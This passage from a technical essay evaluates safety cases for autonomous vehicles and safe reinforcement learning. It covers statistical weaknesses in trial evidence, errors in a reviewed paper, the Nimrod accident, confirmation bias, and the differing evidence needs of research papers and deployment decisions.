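The vehicle passed both sets of random trials but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to stage 3. These failures are a good argument for a separate verification team, because the developers' own results gave them no reason to look further.

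The example also shows that a structured process can still leave weak inferences in a safety case. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials doesn't establish a true rate of at least 60%, because a true rate of about 58% could easily have produced it. If the true rate were 60.2%, it would take roughly 160,000 trials to show that the requirement is met. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the evidence is an average across missions. A vehicle that spent 32 steps in unsafe zones on half its missions and none on the rest would average 16.

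The paper's reward formula has a sign error. It subtracts a penalty of −10 for a collision, so the vehicle gains ten points for crashing. The formal requirements also swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", so read literally they require a crash on at least 60% of missions. Both are probably misprints, because the trained vehicle rarely crashed, but a reviewer of a real safety case would have to check the program to be sure.

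The verifiers also used model checking, which calculates probabilities exactly from a simplified model of the vehicle. This gave a success rate of 60.4%, close to the results of the random trials. The agreement offers limited reassurance because the verifiers estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 more runs of the same simulator. Imrie and colleagues say that this simulator captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly. This is a fair assumption for an illustration with no physical vehicle, but in a real safety case it would be the sub-claim that needed the most evidence. The researchers plan a demonstration with a physical robot.

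### Criticisms of safety cases

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) objected that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and argued that analysts should try to show that it is unsafe. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod had a recent safety case when a fire destroyed it over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case should have identified the danger, and that a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work.

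A long safety case can also create confidence that its parts don't justify. The five sub-claims for the lane change must all be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%. Adding another required sub-claim can only lower that chance, though the extra pages of evidence may make a reader feel more certain.

Pieces of evidence that look separate may share an assumption. Suppose that random runs, a directed search and a reachability proof each have a 10% chance of missing a particular fault, for reasons specific to that method. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. Suppose also that all three use the same tyre model, and that there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong in a way that hides the fault. The chance that all three miss it rises to about 10%, and adding a fourth method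 with the same tyre model would barely reduce it.

The best way to counter confirmation bias is to make the search for defeaters part of the work, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). For the lane change, one defeater is that all the paired drives used new tyres. The engineers can repeat some drives with worn tyres. If the gap stays below 0.25 metres, they have answered the doubt. If it doesn't, they can improve the simulator or restrict the claim to cars with enough tread. If they have no time to do either, they leave the doubt in the document for the person who approves the car to see. Listing the assumptions behind each item of evidence also shows which items share a tyre model.

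Listing defeaters addresses only the doubts that somebody thinks of. Fisac and colleagues' drone crashed because of a fan whose effects their model left out, and a list of defeaters based on that model might have left them out too. Physical trials and monitoring in service are partly meant to catch problems missing from the list.

Independent review helps for the same reason, since an outsider may think of different doubts, but the reviewer has to check the work properly. The Nimrod Review criticised the safety case's independent adviser for approving work without doing so. Sharing a simulator can also limit independence. A European Commission proposal to explain the UN rules, *ADS: Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1.* (2026), would let assessors run their confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope of the toolchain. If assessors use the manufacturer's own simulator, they can find scenarios that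 the manufacturer overlooked, but their results will share any errors in its tyre model.

I think these criticisms are mostly arguments for better safety cases. The alternatives have the same problems, but they are harder to see. A regulator who relies on a fixed list of tests also assumes that the tests represent real driving, and without a safety case nobody has to write that assumption down.

### What a paper needs and what a deployment needs

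Almost no research paper on safe reinforcement learning contains a safety case. Most do not need one, because they usually make claims about a method rather than support a decision to deploy one version of one machine.

| | Research paper | Deployment decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The method works if the stated assumptions hold | This version is safe enough in these conditions |
| Simulator | May be simple or invented, if fully described | Validated for this use |
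| Number of runs | Enough to support the numbers in the paper | Enough to support the acceptable failure probability |
| Assumptions | Stated clearly enough for others to check | Checked on the real system, and monitored |
| Independent check | Reviewers, and researchers who rerun the code | Assessors with access to the design and the machine |
| Later changes | A new version of the paper | New evidence for each update that could affect safety |

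It would be unreasonable to reject a new theorem because it hadn't been tested in 3,000 lane changes on a motorway. Few laboratories could run that test, and a method may be worth publishing years before anyone builds a vehicle around it. To meet the research standard, the lane-change paper needed much less work: a constraint that some path can satisfy, the size of the change in dynamics, and one more run with the retuned weights fixed from the start.

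The opposite mistake is to treat a publishable example as part of the case for deployment. Authors encourage this mistake by writing that a simulation "validates" a general safety claim. They can make a paper useful to a later safety case by stating assumptions as physical quantities that an engineer can measure. NASA's reporting rule would also suit papers, because one sentence is enough to state that nobody has estimated the uncertainty of a simulated result.
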